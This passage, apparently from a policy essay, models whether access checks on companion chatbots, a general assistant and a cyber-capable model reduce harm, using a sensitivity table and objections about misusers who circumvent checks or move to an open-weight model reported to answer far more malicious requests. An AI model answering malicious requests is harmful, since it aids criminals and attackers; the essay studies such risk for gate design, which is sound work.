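| q at its lowest | −13% | +5% | −7% |
| q at its highest | −37% | −13% | −24% |
| v at its lowest | – | +2% | −10% |
| v at its highest | – | −3% | −17% |
| e at its lowest | – | +2% | −9% |
| e at its highest | – | −7% | −14% |
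| p at its lowest | −26% | −2% | −17% |
| p at its highest | −23% | +1% | +4% |

For companion apps, the risk ratio is the only input that could by itself turn the result into an increase in harm. That would require teenagers to move to apps far worse than Replika, so a survey of where they went would be the most useful evidence. For the general assistant, changing any one of the five inputs can reverse the sign of the result, and r has the largest effect. For the cyber model, only p can reverse it. The gate would increase harm overall if shutting out honest defenders caused extra harm greater than about 17% of the harm attackers would do with open access, and nobody has tried to measure that extra harm.

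### Objections to the estimate

The most basic objection is that the figures measure use rather than harm. Brown and colleagues make no claim about whether people were better off for watching less. There is some precedent for multiplying use by a failure rate. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) estimates how many conversations young Americans have with each chatbot about a given problem, then multiplies by how often the chatbot's answers fall short. It estimates that about 100,000 of teenagers' interactions with ChatGPT about self-injury lacked enough empathy or understanding. But an inadequate answer does not necessarily injure anyone, and the effect of an hour with a chatbot may vary greatly from person to person.

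The objection is strongest where the shares are shares of people, as in the Australian figures. The Australian teenagers who stopped may have been light users at little risk. If those who stop account for only 5% of the harm, the companion app's benefit is about half as large (−13%). The formula still works with shares of harm, but nobody has measured those.

Averages can also hide a few dangerous users. Suppose that misusers cause a tenth of the harm on a general assistant and are twice as likely as other people to move, and that 60% of them move, 5% stop, 20% pass the check and 15% circumvent it. One in five of the misusers who move goes to an open-weight model like the one that answered 12 times as many malicious requests in the CAISI test, and the rest go to services as strict as the first. The average risk ratio for misusers who move is then 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, compared with 1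 for ordinary users.

Harm from misusers then more than doubles, harm from everyone else falls by 7%, and the total rises by about 6% instead of falling by 1%. But if the open-weight model's answers were half as useful to a criminal, the total would again fall by about 1%. To find out whether its gate works, a company should therefore estimate misusers separately, starting with the accounts it has already flagged.

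The formula also leaves out lost benefits, and for general assistants this objection is decisive. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) studied teenagers who relied heavily on companion chatbots. They accepted limits on sexual content but objected to also losing emotional and creative support, and some described an age limit as taking away a way of coping. One stopped using a platform that asked for a face check, for fear of being hacked or identified.

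With the central figures, the companion gate is worthwhile only if the benefits lost by those who stop are worth less than 1.25 times the harm their use was doing (0.25 ÷ 0.20). That condition may well hold for many teenagers in crisis, given how badly these apps performed in the tests. For the general assistant the threshold is about 0.2, and most adults surely gain far more than that from an assistant they choose to use. Checking all of them would therefore probably do more harm than good, even if it reduced misuse slightly.

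Finally, the shares and ratios change as the alternatives improve. Safer rivals lower the risk ratio for ordinary users. GPT-5.5 did much better on CAREBench than GPT-5.4, and companies may have made unannounced changes to the products that Liao and colleagues tested between May and July 2026. More capable free models raise the ratio for attackers. If the ratio for the cyber model had been 0.35 for seven months of a year and 0.85 for the other five, the gate would have reduced harm by about 29% over the year, but by only 12% in the final months. A company can slow that decline by moving the gate to each new model and removing it from old ones, since a check does little for defenders once attackers can download a model with the same abilities.
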